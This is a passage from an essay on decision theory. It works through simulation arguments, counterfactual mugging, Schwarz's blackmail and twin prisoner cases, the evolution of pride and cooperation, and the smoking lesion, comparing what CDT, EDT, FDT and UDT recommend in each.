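*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies this idea to Newcomb's problem. Its agent thinks it 50% likely that it is the simulation. If it is, it assumes its real counterpart is equally likely to take one box or two. If it is real, it assumes the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Taking one box then has an expected value of $750,250, and taking both $250,750, provided that a simulated agent wants its real counterpart to have the money. The post's author admits that it relies on an assumption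 that may not be reasonable, but says a designer might want to build that assumption into an agent. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* also suggests that uncertainty about which copy one is may work where it is unclear whether precommitment would.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that the man knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. His second reply is that decision theory generally assumes a self-interested agent, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real man.

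Two commenters objected to the stipulation about consciousness on different grounds. One doubted that an unconscious simulation could predict a person perfectly. He argued that being able to imagine such a simulation doesn't make it possible, since he could also imagine three positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³, and no such numbers exist. But the predictor in the leg case is only 99.9% accurate, and people often predict each other without creating a second conscious person. The other commenter gave an example of this, although he was criticizing Bentham's Bulldog. He could read what Bentham's Bulldog has written and imagine him facing the two boxes. The imagined man would insist that he was conscious and take both boxes, and the real man would lose the prize.

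The other objection, from a commenter who called the leg case a straw man, concerns the simulation's input. If the man reasons "I am conscious, so I am real", an accurate simulation has to reason the same way. The predictor therefore tells the simulation that it is conscious, and it wrongly concludes that it is real. If she doesn't tell it this, the simulation and the man have different inputs, so their outputs needn't match and FDT no longer recommends cutting off the leg.

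That goes too far, because the predictor can give the simulation the information that it is conscious without making it conscious. The man and the simulation then compute the same function on the same inputs, as FDT requires, although only the man has experiences. He is right that he is real, and the simulation contains nobody who could be mistaken about it. FDT still recommends cutting, because its formula uses only the function's output. Bentham's Bulldog's stipulation therefore defeats the reply that the man might be the simulation, but it does not affect FDT's own argument for cutting.

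His answer about self-interest applies even if the simulation is conscious. If a simulated man who cares only about himself cuts off his leg, he loses it, or at least seems to, so that a stranger can wake up. If he is the real man, he loses it for nothing. A self-interested CDT agent should therefore keep the leg, however likely he thinks it is that he is the simulation.

A commenter who accepted this thought that a little goodwill toward one's counterpart would change the answer in Newcomb's problem to taking one box. The simulation probably ends as soon as it has chosen, so it loses nothing by taking one box. If an agent thinks it is 50% likely to be the simulation, it only has to care about its counterpart 0.1% as much as about itself, because taking one box costs it $1,000 if it is real and gets its counterpart $1,000,000 if it is the simulation.

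The sleeper needs far more goodwill. If his leg is worth $300,000 and the simulation ends before he picks up the knife, he has to care about the real man at least 30% as much as about himself. If the simulation continues and he feels the loss there too, he has to care at least 60% as much. In that case, even if he cares about them both equally, he should cut only if the leg is worth less than $500,000, or about $333,000 if he expects the real man to lose a leg as well. FDT's threshold was $999,000, so the possibility of being the simulation doesn't reproduce FDT's verdict. If the leg is worth $700,000, FDT recommends cutting it off and the simulation argument doesn't.

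The same commenter saw this as an argument against FDT. They argued that if an agent might be the simulation and cares about its counterpart, plain CDT already recommends taking one box, so a new theory isn't needed. Another reader insisted that taking one transparent box is correct even when the predictor doesn't run a detailed simulation. That is closer to what FDT implies, so a defender of FDT can't rely on the agent's uncertainty about whether it is the simulation.

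### Which of them he is

A defender could instead deny that the simulated man and the real one are strangers. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper that introduced FDT, took this approach in an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether a person can control the past. Soares holds that if the same mind is running in two places and has seen the same things in both, then both copies are "you", and no further fact singles one out. When you raise your arm, two arms go up, and neither copy needs to influence the other.

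Soares distinguishes a whole mind from the part of it that makes a particular decision. Only a copy of his whole mind would draw the same picture on a whiteboard as he does. But many predictors who couldn't guess the picture could still tell that he will take one box, because they only need to work out what his decision procedure returns in a simple problem. In his view, the algorithm he follows controls both such a prediction and him, and he wouldn't say that he personally controls the prediction.

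Carlsmith said this would still feel somewhat magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. If his decision algorithm were also running in a creature ten light years away, he would feel that he was controlling something distant. Soares compared this to two players who recognize the same game, do the same calculation and make the same move. He said neither player controls the other, although the calculation governs both. Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent but suspected they would soon be debating only how best to talk.

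The choice of description matters if the sleeper cares only about himself. If the predictor ran his whole mind through thirty years of simulated life, then by Soares's account the simulated man was also him, and he could have a selfish reason to cut. But he would also have to count the loss of the simulated leg. He would lose two legs for every real awakening, so cutting would be the better policy only if L were below about half of W.

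If she modelled only the part of him that makes the decision, the simulation contained nobody an egoist would care about. The sleeper shares only a decision procedure with it, as he might share a method of arithmetic with a stranger who learned from the same book. FDT still recommends cutting, and at the full threshold of 0.999W, because there is no loss of a simulated leg to count against it. Its recommendation is therefore strongest in the version where he can't appeal to a shared identity with the simulation.

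### Paying for a toss that went the other way

In counterfactual mugging, the only version of the agent that could gain from the sacrifice is in a situation that never arose. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she explains all this and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay, knowing it will never play again.

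If her predictions are perfect, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If she is right with probability r, paying is the better policy when:

5,000 × (2r − 1) > 50, which means r > 0.505.

UDT recommends paying, and so does FDT as long as the agent doesn't treat the result of the toss as fixed. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the agent knows it can't receive the $10,000. This case has the same structure as the $2 bet that a commenter on MacAskill's critique described, except that the agent also gives money to someone who risked none of her own in the world where the coin landed tails.

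*Updateless Decision Theory* treats the refusal as dynamic inconsistency, where an agent's earlier and later choices conflict. CDT and EDT agents would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but they refuse when the time comes. The article compares them with someone who would rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year, but who switches to the $100 once it is close. Such a person can fix the problem by discounting future rewards at a constant rate. But the agent who refuses the mugger has learned how the coin landed, while the impatient person has learned nothing new, and people often have good reason to change their plans when they learn something.

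*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes counterfactual mugging from cases in which reasoning from an earlier standpoint benefits the agent in its actual situation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gains nothing in its own situation by paying. The gains go to other possible selves, which it no longer believes in, and whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on its prior beliefs. At these stakes, the agent should pay if it originally gave heads a probability above about 1%, and keep its money if the probability was lower.

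A commenter on that post adds that the agent facing the mugger exists whether or not it pays. This is not true of the sleeper if his predictor is perfect, because a man who would keep his leg never wakes up. Nobody who wakes therefore has reason to regret a policy of cutting. In the mugging, however good the predictor is, half of those who would refuse see tails, as do half of those who would pay, and the refusers who see tails each leave $100 richer than the payers who do.

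In *Against dynamic consistency*, the blogger Anthony DiGiovanni objects that an updateless policy maximizes money only for an agent still uncertain about the outcome. If the later self won't follow the policy, he blames the earlier self for not binding its successor.

Another commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* applies the argument from commitment to the mugging, arguing that an agent would accept a chance today to become one that pays tomorrow. Parfit's objection to that argument applies here too.

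### How an agent comes to care only about itself

The mugging is easier to understand if one asks what makes the agent who sees tails a different person, with different interests, from the one who would have seen heads. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai approaches this question by describing three ways to design a selfish agent.

| Design | What it cares about | Pays after tails? |
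|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | what it perceives, such as its own pleasure | no |
| Fixed description | whoever fits a detailed description of itself that it received when it was created | yes |
| Narrowing | everyone at first, but after each observation only those who have made the same observation | no |

Dai illustrates the perception-based design with a simplified agent that first gives each result of the toss a probability of one half. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives tails a probability of 1, so paying has no expected benefit. The narrowing agent can remember that heads was possible, but it refuses because, as soon as it saw tails, it stopped caring about the self who would have seen heads. An agent with a fixed description goes on caring about both selves, because both fit the description.

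The agents that refuse would want to redesign themselves. Dai shows this with an example that needs no predictor. Someone is about to copy an egoist, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has an equal chance of becoming either copy, so the selfish choice is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units to it and the generous choice 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit. It therefore hopes the chooser will be generous. But the chooser, also an egoist, has no interest in the other copy and takes the single unit.

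Both copies in this example are real, so the generous choice gives pleasure to somebody, whereas nobody receives the $10,000 in the mugging. But the egoist changes its mind in both cases, and an agent that foresaw this would change itself beforehand if it could. Dai's example shows that egoism alone can make an agent disagree with its earlier self, even when it is clear who benefits.

Dai points out that people can't have started with the fixed-description design, because nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. One commenter replied that a brain doesn't need a description if it can point. A number that marks a place in a computer file works the same way, leading to the right data as long as it stays on the same computer. But pointing fails when the pointer is copied. The number leads to different data on another computer, just as two copies of a person who cares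 about "me" care about different people.

Dai considers it plausible that people are selfish because they have one of the designs that refuse, or because they once had one and have since changed themselves into agents with a fixed description. He doesn't conclude that they should therefore refuse, and he describes several options without choosing among them. They could freeze their present selfish values so that later observations don't narrow them further, or they could treat the earlier narrowing as a mistake and undo it. Someone who undid all of it, back to before the first observation, would no longer be selfish. They might also keep a theory that an ideal reasoner would abandon, because they don't want to think in too alien a way.

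In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which concerns agents who don't know which of several copies they are, what an agent should choose depends on whose gains it cares about. In one example, a fair coin is tossed, and one copy of a person is woken if it lands heads or two if it lands tails. Each copy is offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The copies all agree that the coin was fair, and because they are identical, they all make the same choice. If they care about everyone's total winnings, they should pay up to about 67 cents, because two tickets win after tails and only one loses after heads. If each cares only about its own winnings, it counts one ticket either way and should pay up to 50 cents.

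Calling the sleeper self-regarding is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether he cares about a simulation of himself, or about the man he would have been if the predictor had left him asleep. Bentham's Bulldog's argument assumes that the sleeper cares about neither.

### Updatelessness as a preference

Some people conclude that updatelessness is a preference about other possible worlds. The reader who told Heighn that the son in Procreation "already exists" similarly treated caring how many branches of reality contain oneself as a preference. On this account, the agent who pays the mugger values the $10,000 it would have received in the other world, the agent who refuses does not, and neither has made a mistake.

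This reading is easy to construct with expected utility, because only the product of probability and utility affects a choice. An updateless agent still gives heads a weight of one half after seeing tails. A second agent could update fully, accept that heads never happened, and still care about its unrealized self. If it valued a dollar for that self at more than 1% of a dollar of its own, the $10,000 would be worth more to it than the $100. It could therefore pay, as the updateless agent does, while agreeing with everyone else about the coin.

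In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the interviewer Robert Wiblin asks whether the disagreement over decision theory is largely semantic, and the researcher Paul Christiano says that for updatelessness it is. He suggests that different communities are interested in different questions and use words like "right" differently. If he is correct, the two sides could agree about everything that would happen to payers and refusers and disagree only about what to call rational.

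But caring about the other world isn't enough to make an agent pay. That concern can replace the refusal to update, but not subjunctive dependence. A CDT agent that cares about its unrealized self exactly as much as about itself still keeps its $100, because paying doesn't cause the predictor in that world to make a different forecast. To pay, it would need to believe that its choice and her forecast are linked. EDT links them through evidence, and FDT links them by supposing a different output for the shared function.

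The preference is also hard to describe when the bet depends on a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because a distant digit of pi turned out to be odd, and would have paid $10,000 had it been even. An agent that couldn't calculate the digit beforehand would have wanted to accept the bet. If many worlds exist, an agent facing an ordinary coin can perhaps say that it is paying for the sake of a real person in another world. But pi has the same digits in every world, so no version of the agent receives the $10,000. An agent that pays in this case because of a preference must therefore care about a version of itself that couldn't have existed.

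It is also unclear how much mathematics such an agent should forget. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagines a predictor who asks for $1 and would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. After some discussion, he decided that one probably shouldn't pay. Everyone who understands the question knows that the second prime is 3, and an agent that ignored this would be open to endless absurd requests. But the discussion produced no obvious way to distinguish this request from one about a large number that nobody has yet tested for primality. An agent that knows a few shortcuts for recognizing primes already has some information about such a number, and UDT doesn't specify which shortcuts it should use before it chooses a policy.

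Soares defends FDT without appealing to unusual preferences. The traveller in the desert would rather live than keep his money, and he pays because he imagines that refusing would have left him to die. Soares therefore denies that FDT agents turn down a guaranteed payoff. He thinks they disagree with causalists about what would happen if they refused, and that a causalist who objects should say FDT gets this wrong. Carlsmith thought an objector might well say so, and that believing something false about the consequences of one's act could be worse than having a strange view of rationality. Soares agreed that this was the right objection to make.

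Soares explains why he imagines the desert by telling someone that they may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that they are going to choose the bonk. Choosing the cookie would make the second statement false, so the offer doesn't settle what they would get if they chose it. Similarly, if the driver is certain to be right, a traveller who is in the city and refuses to pay contradicts the story. The storyteller has to say what happens to a traveller who would refuse, and Soares has him die in the desert.

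Soares handles imperfect predictors by dividing the problem into two cases. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time could be one who reads the sleeper correctly 99.8% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Everyone agrees that he should keep his leg if she tossed a coin. If she read him correctly, he could not be awake thirty years later with no intention of cutting, so Soares would have him imagine that he never woke. Together, the two cases favour cutting.

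Carlsmith suggested a way out. A man who is already in the city can reason that, if he refuses, the driver must have been one of those who guessed. Likewise, the sleeper can decide to keep both legs and conclude that the predictor tossed a coin. Soares answered that this treats her method as something the man controls, when his decision has no influence on whether she was paying attention. But the causalist doesn't need to claim any such influence. He can say that the man is only finding out which kind of forecast she made, and that he is awake in either case.

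Soares's defence doesn't extend to counterfactual mugging. An agent that refuses to pay after tails contradicts nothing in the story, even if the predictor is perfect, because the predictor never forecast that it would pay. When the agent imagines refusing, it imagines keeping $100. To recommend paying, FDT has to count money in a history that the agent knows didn't happen, and holding the agent's preferences fixed doesn't explain why FDT should count it.

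A defender can say that before the toss the agent had preferences about both histories, and that seeing tails gave it no reason to revise them. It wanted $10,000 if the coin landed heads, and it still prefers the history in which it would have got the money. The causalist can accept that too. People often go on preferring things they know they can't have, without giving anything up for them. The two sides disagree about whether an agent that keeps its $100 has made an error. If updatelessness is only a preference, an agent without it has done nothing wrong, and neither has a sleeper who wakes up, lives for thirty years, and keeps his leg.

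## Refusing a blackmailer at the cost of ruin

Counterfactual mugging costs an updateless agent $100, but in Schwarz's Blackmail case, an FDT agent can be ruined because it refuses to pay $1.

### Donald and Stormy

Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. She can threaten to reveal it unless he pays her. If he refuses and exposes her, his secret comes out too, and both of them suffer. Donald would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so threatening him is in her interest. If she knew he would refuse, she would leave him alone.

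Schwarz then makes refusing much worse for Donald than paying, since the secret would ruin him and Stormy wants only $1, once. She is extremely good at predicting his reaction but not infallible, so she might blackmail him even if he would refuse. Donald is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers. This removes the usual reason for refusing blackmail, which still applied in the ransomware version of Bomb.

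CDT and EDT agents both pay, because Stormy has already made her threat and losing $1 is better than ruin. An FDT agent supposes that its decision function returns "refuse", in which case Stormy probably foresaw the refusal and never made the threat. If she predicts reliably enough, FDT therefore recommends refusing, as UDT does. Schwarz calls that recommendation insane but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

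### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

To find out when refusing is the better policy, suppose a fraction u of blackmailers threaten everyone. The rest predict perfectly who would pay and threaten only those people. Let R be the cost of ruin in dollars.

| Policy | Blackmailer acts on her forecast (1 − u) | Blackmailer threatens everyone (u) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | loses $1 | loses $1 | $1 |
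| Refuse | no threat, loses nothing | ruined, loses R | uR |

Refusing is the better policy only when uR is below $1. If ruin costs $100,000, u has to be below 1 in 100,000. Suppose u is 1 in 1,000,000. Among a million people who would refuse, one is ruined, so together they lose $100,000. A million people who would pay lose $1,000,000 between them. The policy of refusing saves each person 90 cents on average.

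If 1 in 1,000 blackmailers threaten everyone, refusing has an expected loss of $100, so FDT recommends paying the $1. Few human blackmailers could predict their victims' responses well enough for FDT to recommend refusing. The more damaging the secret, the more accurate the blackmailer's predictions must be. If ruin costs $10,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when fewer than 1 in 10,000,000 blackmailers threaten everyone.

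A commenter named James raised this point under Schwarz's post in October 2022. He thought the example relied on the intuition that the size of the demand should matter. If a blackmailer threatens $100,000 of harm, one probably shouldn't pay $99,000 to prevent it, but one probably should pay $1. James said FDT gives the same result. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people unconditionally, an FDT agent pays when the demand is small enough, and the theory determines exactly how small. He called Schwarz's claim that an FDT agent refuses to pay even $1 a major mistake.

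The model supports James's general point. Refusing a demand of D dollars is the better policy when uR is below D. If R is $100,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $99,000 unless more than 99% of blackmailers threaten everyone. If 1% of them threaten everyone, it pays demands below $1,000 and refuses larger ones.

Schwarz replied that FDT may indeed recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he said there could be a highly, though not perfectly, reliable blackmailer whom an FDT agent should refuse to pay even $1, and he asked whether James denied this. The model supports Schwarz, since any u below 1 in 100,000 gives such a blackmailer. Part of the disagreement may have come from the wording of Schwarz's clarification. The version James quoted said only that the blackmailer is not infallible, whereas the post now adds that she is extremely reliable. Without that addition,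 the case doesn't settle whether FDT recommends paying.

If a man who would refuse is threatened anyway, he could conclude that this blackmailer threatens everyone and decide to pay her. Similarly, the sleeper could keep his leg and conclude that the predictor tossed a coin. But a man who reasons this way pays when threatened, so the other blackmailers would threaten him too.

The model also takes u as given. If every blackmailer threatened everyone, an FDT agent would meet any demand less harmful than ruin, so a blackmailer would profit from convincing her victims that she ignores forecasts. The theory then needs an account of how victim and blackmailer respond to each other's policies, which Schwarz's story doesn't include.

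In May 2020, a commenter sent Schwarz another reply, an argument by dxu, a user of the forum LessWrong. According to dxu, the person facing the threat could be either the real Donald or a hypothetical one whom Stormy is only considering, and his decision determines which. He is almost certainly real if he pays and probably hypothetical if he refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice. In the model, a few of the people who refuse a threat are real and ruined, and they can't change that by accepting dxu's argument.

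Although an FDT agent refuses blackmail, it sometimes hands over money without any threat, as in a case that comes from two comments on Schwarz's post. Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that she had been reading about FDT when she paid him. She had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and this amused her enough to pay him the full $20; otherwise she would have paid $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place compares keeping $11 with having received only $10, and returns the $9, whereas a CDT agent keeps the full $20. The FDT agent refuses Stormy and pays Alice because it considers how each of them would have treated someone who chose differently.

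### Twins under arrest

Schwarz's other example has the same structure but involves no threat. The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each serves 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other.

Under CDT, Twinky should confess, because confessing reduces her sentence from 1 year to nothing if her clone stays silent and from 10 years to 5 if her clone confesses. Under FDT, she should stay silent. Her clone computes the same function and so makes the same choice, which means they each get 1 year if she stays silent and 5 years if she confesses. EDT also recommends silence, because her silence is good evidence that her clone will stay silent.

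The clone doesn't have to be a perfect copy. If the two decide alike with probability q, staying silent has an expected sentence of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 years, and confessing has an expected sentence of q × 5. Silence is better when:

10 − 9q < 5q, which means q > 10/14, or about 0.71.

Twinky gives up less than Donald does, because she doesn't know what her clone has decided. If a guard told only Twinky that her clone had stayed silent, her input would differ from her clone's and their outputs would no longer have to match. FDT would then recommend confessing, unless the clone had based her decision on a prediction of how Twinky would respond to that news.

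People often cooperate in laboratory versions of this dilemma, even with a stranger they will meet only once. *Models and Reality* (Barrett, Eells and colleagues, 1999) suggests that they may tell themselves the other player is just like them and will do whatever they do, and so confuse correlation with causation. If so, their cooperation has nothing specifically to do with ethics. A defender of FDT would accept that people reason this way, and would call it a mistake with a stranger who reasons differently but good reasoning with a clone.

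### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz concedes that refusing blackmail and staying silent seem advantageous. Similar situations arguably came up often in human evolution, so one might expect evolution to have produced agents who choose as FDT recommends. He answers that CDT recommends the same behaviour if the agents have different desires. If Donald is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with Stormy than submit, CDT recommends refusing. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, CDT recommends silence.

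To check the second claim, add the two sentences together, since Twinky now wants the smallest total.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years in total | 10 years in total |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years in total | 10 years in total |

Schwarz says that silence becomes the dominant option, though it is only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and is sometimes better. If her clone stays silent, Twinky's silence cuts the total by eight years. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way, as one 10-year sentence or two 5-year sentences. Two caring CDT agents who were each certain that the other would confess could therefore both confess, and neither could reduce the total by switching to silence alone. Any doubt that the other would confess would make silence better.

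If Twinky cares less about her clone than about herself, she also needs some trust in her clone to stay silent. Suppose she counts each year her clone serves as half of one of her own. If her clone stays silent, staying silent is as bad for Twinky as serving 1.5 years herself, and confessing is as bad as serving 5. If her clone confesses, staying silent is as bad as serving 10 years, and confessing is as bad as serving 7.5. She should do whatever her clone does, so under CDT she stays silent only if she thinks her clone is at least 42% likely to do so. An FDT agent doesn't need a separate estimate of what the clone will do, because it supposes that the two decide together.

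Pride can be measured the same way. Let P be the amount Donald would give up to avoid the shame of submitting. Paying Stormy costs him her demand plus P, and refusing costs him R. With R at $100,000 and a demand of $1, a CDT agent refuses only if P is above $99,999, which is almost as much as ruin would cost him.

| Agent, with ruin at $100,000 | Demand $1, u = 1 in 1,000,000 | Demand $1, u = 1% | Demand $5,000, u = 1% |
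|---|---|---|---|
| No pride, follows CDT | pays | pays | pays |
| No pride, follows FDT | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Pride worth $97,000, follows CDT | pays | pays | refuses |
| Pride worth $150,000, follows CDT | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The proudest man is as well protected as the FDT agent from a blackmailer who acts on her forecasts. But he also refuses when 1% of blackmailers threaten everyone, a policy with an expected loss of $1,000 in money and reputation when he could pay $1. His answer depends only on how much he hates to submit and, unlike the FDT agent's, doesn't change with the reliability of the forecast.

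### Whether it is still the same problem

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn argues that Schwarz solves an easier problem, because the twins' game has a different Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing only her own) once the twins care about each other. One could object that a caring agent would never face the original dilemma, but Heighn replies that a theory that fails such an easy problem has a serious flaw and probably fails others. He also finds the repairs ad hoc, since Twinky needs concern for another person and Donald needs pride.

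Heighn is right that concern for others doesn't remedy both cases. If Donald cared about Stormy as much as himself, her gain of $1 would make up for his loss, and refusing would hurt two people he cares about, so he would be even readier to pay.

The figures also support Heighn's claim that the original problem remains. Suppose Donald's pride is worth $150,000, but his secret would cost him $1,000,000. Paying the $1 costs him $150,001 including the shame, so a CDT agent pays. An FDT agent with the same pride refuses as long as fewer than about 15% of blackmailers threaten everyone, so pride has only moved the disagreement to a more damaging secret. Likewise, if the sentence for joint silence were 4 years instead of 1, a Twinky who cared half as much about her clone as about herself would confess under CDT whatever her clone did, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Only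 equal concern removes the dilemma whatever the sentences are, because the twins then want the same thing.

But Schwarz thinks CDT gets the original cases right. In his view, Twinky should confess if she cares only about herself, and a Donald without pride should pay. He changes the agents' preferences to answer the engineering question of how to build agents that do well in a world like ours. Heighn's comparison with a rigged chess program would be fair if Schwarz were trying to make CDT recommend something else to the same agent. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT, but denies that this makes FDT's recommendations correct. In his textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he also holds that games need no special decision theory, because players should maximise expected utility like anyone else.

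James makes a stronger version of Heighn's objection. He argues that changing an agent's goals whenever its strategy does badly removes the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories. This would be a good objection to someone who chose the preferences to fit the act he wanted to recommend. An engineer can avoid it by fixing one set of preferences in advance and accepting whatever CDT then recommends. Schwarz accepts such results, including two-boxing.

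### When a refusal is a sacrifice

If Donald hates submitting more than he fears ruin, he loses his reputation by refusing, but paying would have been worse for him. An FDT agent without pride refuses even though it wants to keep its reputation far more than it wants to keep $1. An observer might see no difference between the two, but only the FDT agent has made a sacrifice by its own standards. In an intermediate case, where Donald's pride is worth $60,000 and he refuses because of FDT, he gives up $39,999 of value at the moment of choice.

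Schwarz mentions pride and a taste for revenge together, but they affect an agent differently before any threat is made. A proud man, who dislikes submitting, loses something whether he pays or refuses, so he hopes that nobody will threaten him. If Donald instead has a taste for revenge and values exposing Stormy at $150,000, a threat that lets him do so at a cost of $100,000 leaves him $50,000 better off, so he has a reason to invite one. A designer who wanted to protect an agent from blackmail would therefore do better to give it a dislike of submitting than a taste for revenge.

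Barrett and colleagues similarly distinguish material losses from losses of utility. They note that nothing in game theory requires utility to measure material resources. Two players who care enough about each other can rationally cooperate, but then they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the players' utilities are part of what defines the game.

When Schwarz writes that neither twin cares what happens to the other, he is therefore setting the figures, and CDT recommends confessing only because of them. Stipulating that an agent cares only about itself rules out a wish to see Stormy suffer, but arguably not pride, since a proud man's wish is about himself. Whether it rules out concern for an exact copy depends on what counts as oneself. It would be clearer to stipulate that the figures already include everything the agent cares about, including pride and conscience. The reader then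 couldn't explain a refusal by adding a motive that the author left out.

Readers who imagine being Donald may find it hard to set aside the humiliation of paying a blackmailer. If refusing seems reasonable to them, they may be agreeing with FDT, or they may only be attributing pride to Donald. A test is to imagine a blackmailer who is known to threaten everybody, whether or not they would pay. FDT recommends paying her $1, so someone who would still refuse is acting on pride.

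### How pride and concern for others could evolve

Schwarz recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) for a fuller account of how evolution could have produced such preferences. Blackburn draws on game theory to explain human motivation and examines emotions such as guilt and shame, which can make cheating or submitting painful in itself.

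Skyrms studies what happens when successful behaviour spreads through a population by inheritance or imitation. His lecture *Evolution and the social contract* (2007) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 1. If pairs form at random in a large population, both types meet the same mix of partners, so defectors do better and take over. Cooperation can survive only if cooperators tend to meet each other.

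Suppose half the population cooperates, and each type meets its own kind with probability s. Cooperators then average 3s + (1 − s) and defectors average 2s + 4(1 − s), so cooperators do better when s is above 0.75. Twinky's threshold of 0.71 comes from a similar calculation, which uses her clone's similarity to her instead of the probability of meeting one's own kind. But the cooperators needn't calculate anything or follow any decision theory. They may cooperate because they care about their relatives, who are the people they mostly meet.

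Someone who expects to meet the same partner again can also cooperate out of self-interest, if people return good treatment for good and bad for bad. Skyrms quotes David Hume on doing a service to another "without bearing him any real kindness". In Schwarz's version, Twinky has no future dealings to protect, so someone who cooperated only out of self-interest would confess, while someone who really cared about her clone wouldn't.

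Pride is closer to what Skyrms calls spite, which is harming oneself to harm someone else more. Negative correlation, where individuals mostly meet types unlike their own, can favour spite. One strain of *E. coli* makes a poison that kills other strains, but it reproduces less as a result. In a well-stirred beaker, a few of these bacteria do too little damage to make up for reproducing less, but in a petri dish, where they affect mainly their neighbours, a clump of them can take over.

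Among animals that fight repeatedly, fighting too hard can do an animal more good than harm if the reputation it earns makes later contests easier to win. Skyrms notes that one could call this self-interest in the larger game instead of spite, and he finds both views useful. A tendency to refuse blackmail could spread for the same reason, if victims who once ruined a blackmailer along with themselves had less trouble afterwards. But Donald is certain that nobody will ever threaten him again, so if he refuses out of inherited pride, he is acting on a motive that may have protected his ancestors but does nothing for him.

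Such a motive deters others only if they know about it and it survives second thoughts. Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, illustrates both conditions with the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which destroys all human life if the Soviet Union is attacked. The Soviet leaders would want to switch it off once an attack had begun, so its builders made it explode if anyone tampers with it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* credits the economist Robert Frank with the idea that morality evolved to help people commit themselves to behaviour that would otherwise be irrational. It argues that this could also explain why other animals that live in similar groups and meet about as often haven't evolved similar moral sentiments.

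Barrett and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about human history from such models yet. They want evidence that the relevant tendencies pass from parents to children, and that early humans faced the games in the models. People in small bands would almost never have met only once, so one-off prisoner's dilemmas were probably rare. This is less of a problem for explaining pride than for explaining cooperation between strangers, because a reputation for refusing would have been most useful in small bands.

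These explanations don't show that anyone ought to refuse. Skyrms says that an evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do". Natural selection could in principle just as well have favoured agents who reason as FDT recommends as proud ones. Pride protects Donald only as long as he keeps it. If, after Stormy had made her demand, he could take a pill that removed his pride, he would lose $1 instead of $100,000. But if Stormy foresaw this, she would threaten him.

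## Giving up smoking when it does no harm

FDT tells Donald to risk ruin because Stormy's threat depends on a forecast of what he will do. FDT's defenders don't think that every correlation with a choice can justify a loss. Their standard counterexample is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms. In that case, critics accuse EDT, rather than FDT, of recommending a pointless sacrifice.

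In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that gives them an urge to smoke and also often causes cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than abstainers. An agent would enjoy smoking but can't tell whether she has the lesion, and she is deciding whether to smoke.

### What the statistics are worth

Suppose smoking gives her pleasure worth $1,000, cancer is a loss of $1,000,000, and 20% of smokers and 2% of abstainers get cancer. These rates could arise if a quarter of people with the lesion get cancer and nobody else does:

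| | 1,000 smokers | 1,000 abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 800, of whom 200 get cancer | 80, of whom 20 get cancer |
| Don't have it | 200, none with cancer | 920, none with cancer |

EDT compares the two columns:

- Smoking: $1,000 − 0.20 × $1,000,000 = −$199,000.
- Abstaining: −0.02 × $1,000,000 = −$20,000.

An EDT agent therefore abstains. She would do so whenever the cancer rate was more than 0.1 percentage points higher among smokers.

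A CDT agent compares the cells within each row. With the lesion, she has a 25% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, and without it she has none. In either case, smoking adds $1,000 and doesn't change her chance of cancer, so she smokes.

FDT also recommends smoking. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output FDT supposes. UDT gives the same recommendation if it treats suppositions about her output in the same way, instead of treating her policy as evidence about the lesion.

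Yudkowsky and Soares add that the lesion works by making people like smoking, so their FDT agent, Fiona, values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. She doesn't know whether she is running the decision function of someone who loves smoking or of someone who doesn't. Supposing that the smoking-lover's function returns "smoke" changes what she does only if she has the lesion, so smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that she has it. If that probability is 44%, the share of people in the table with the lesion, the advantage is $440.

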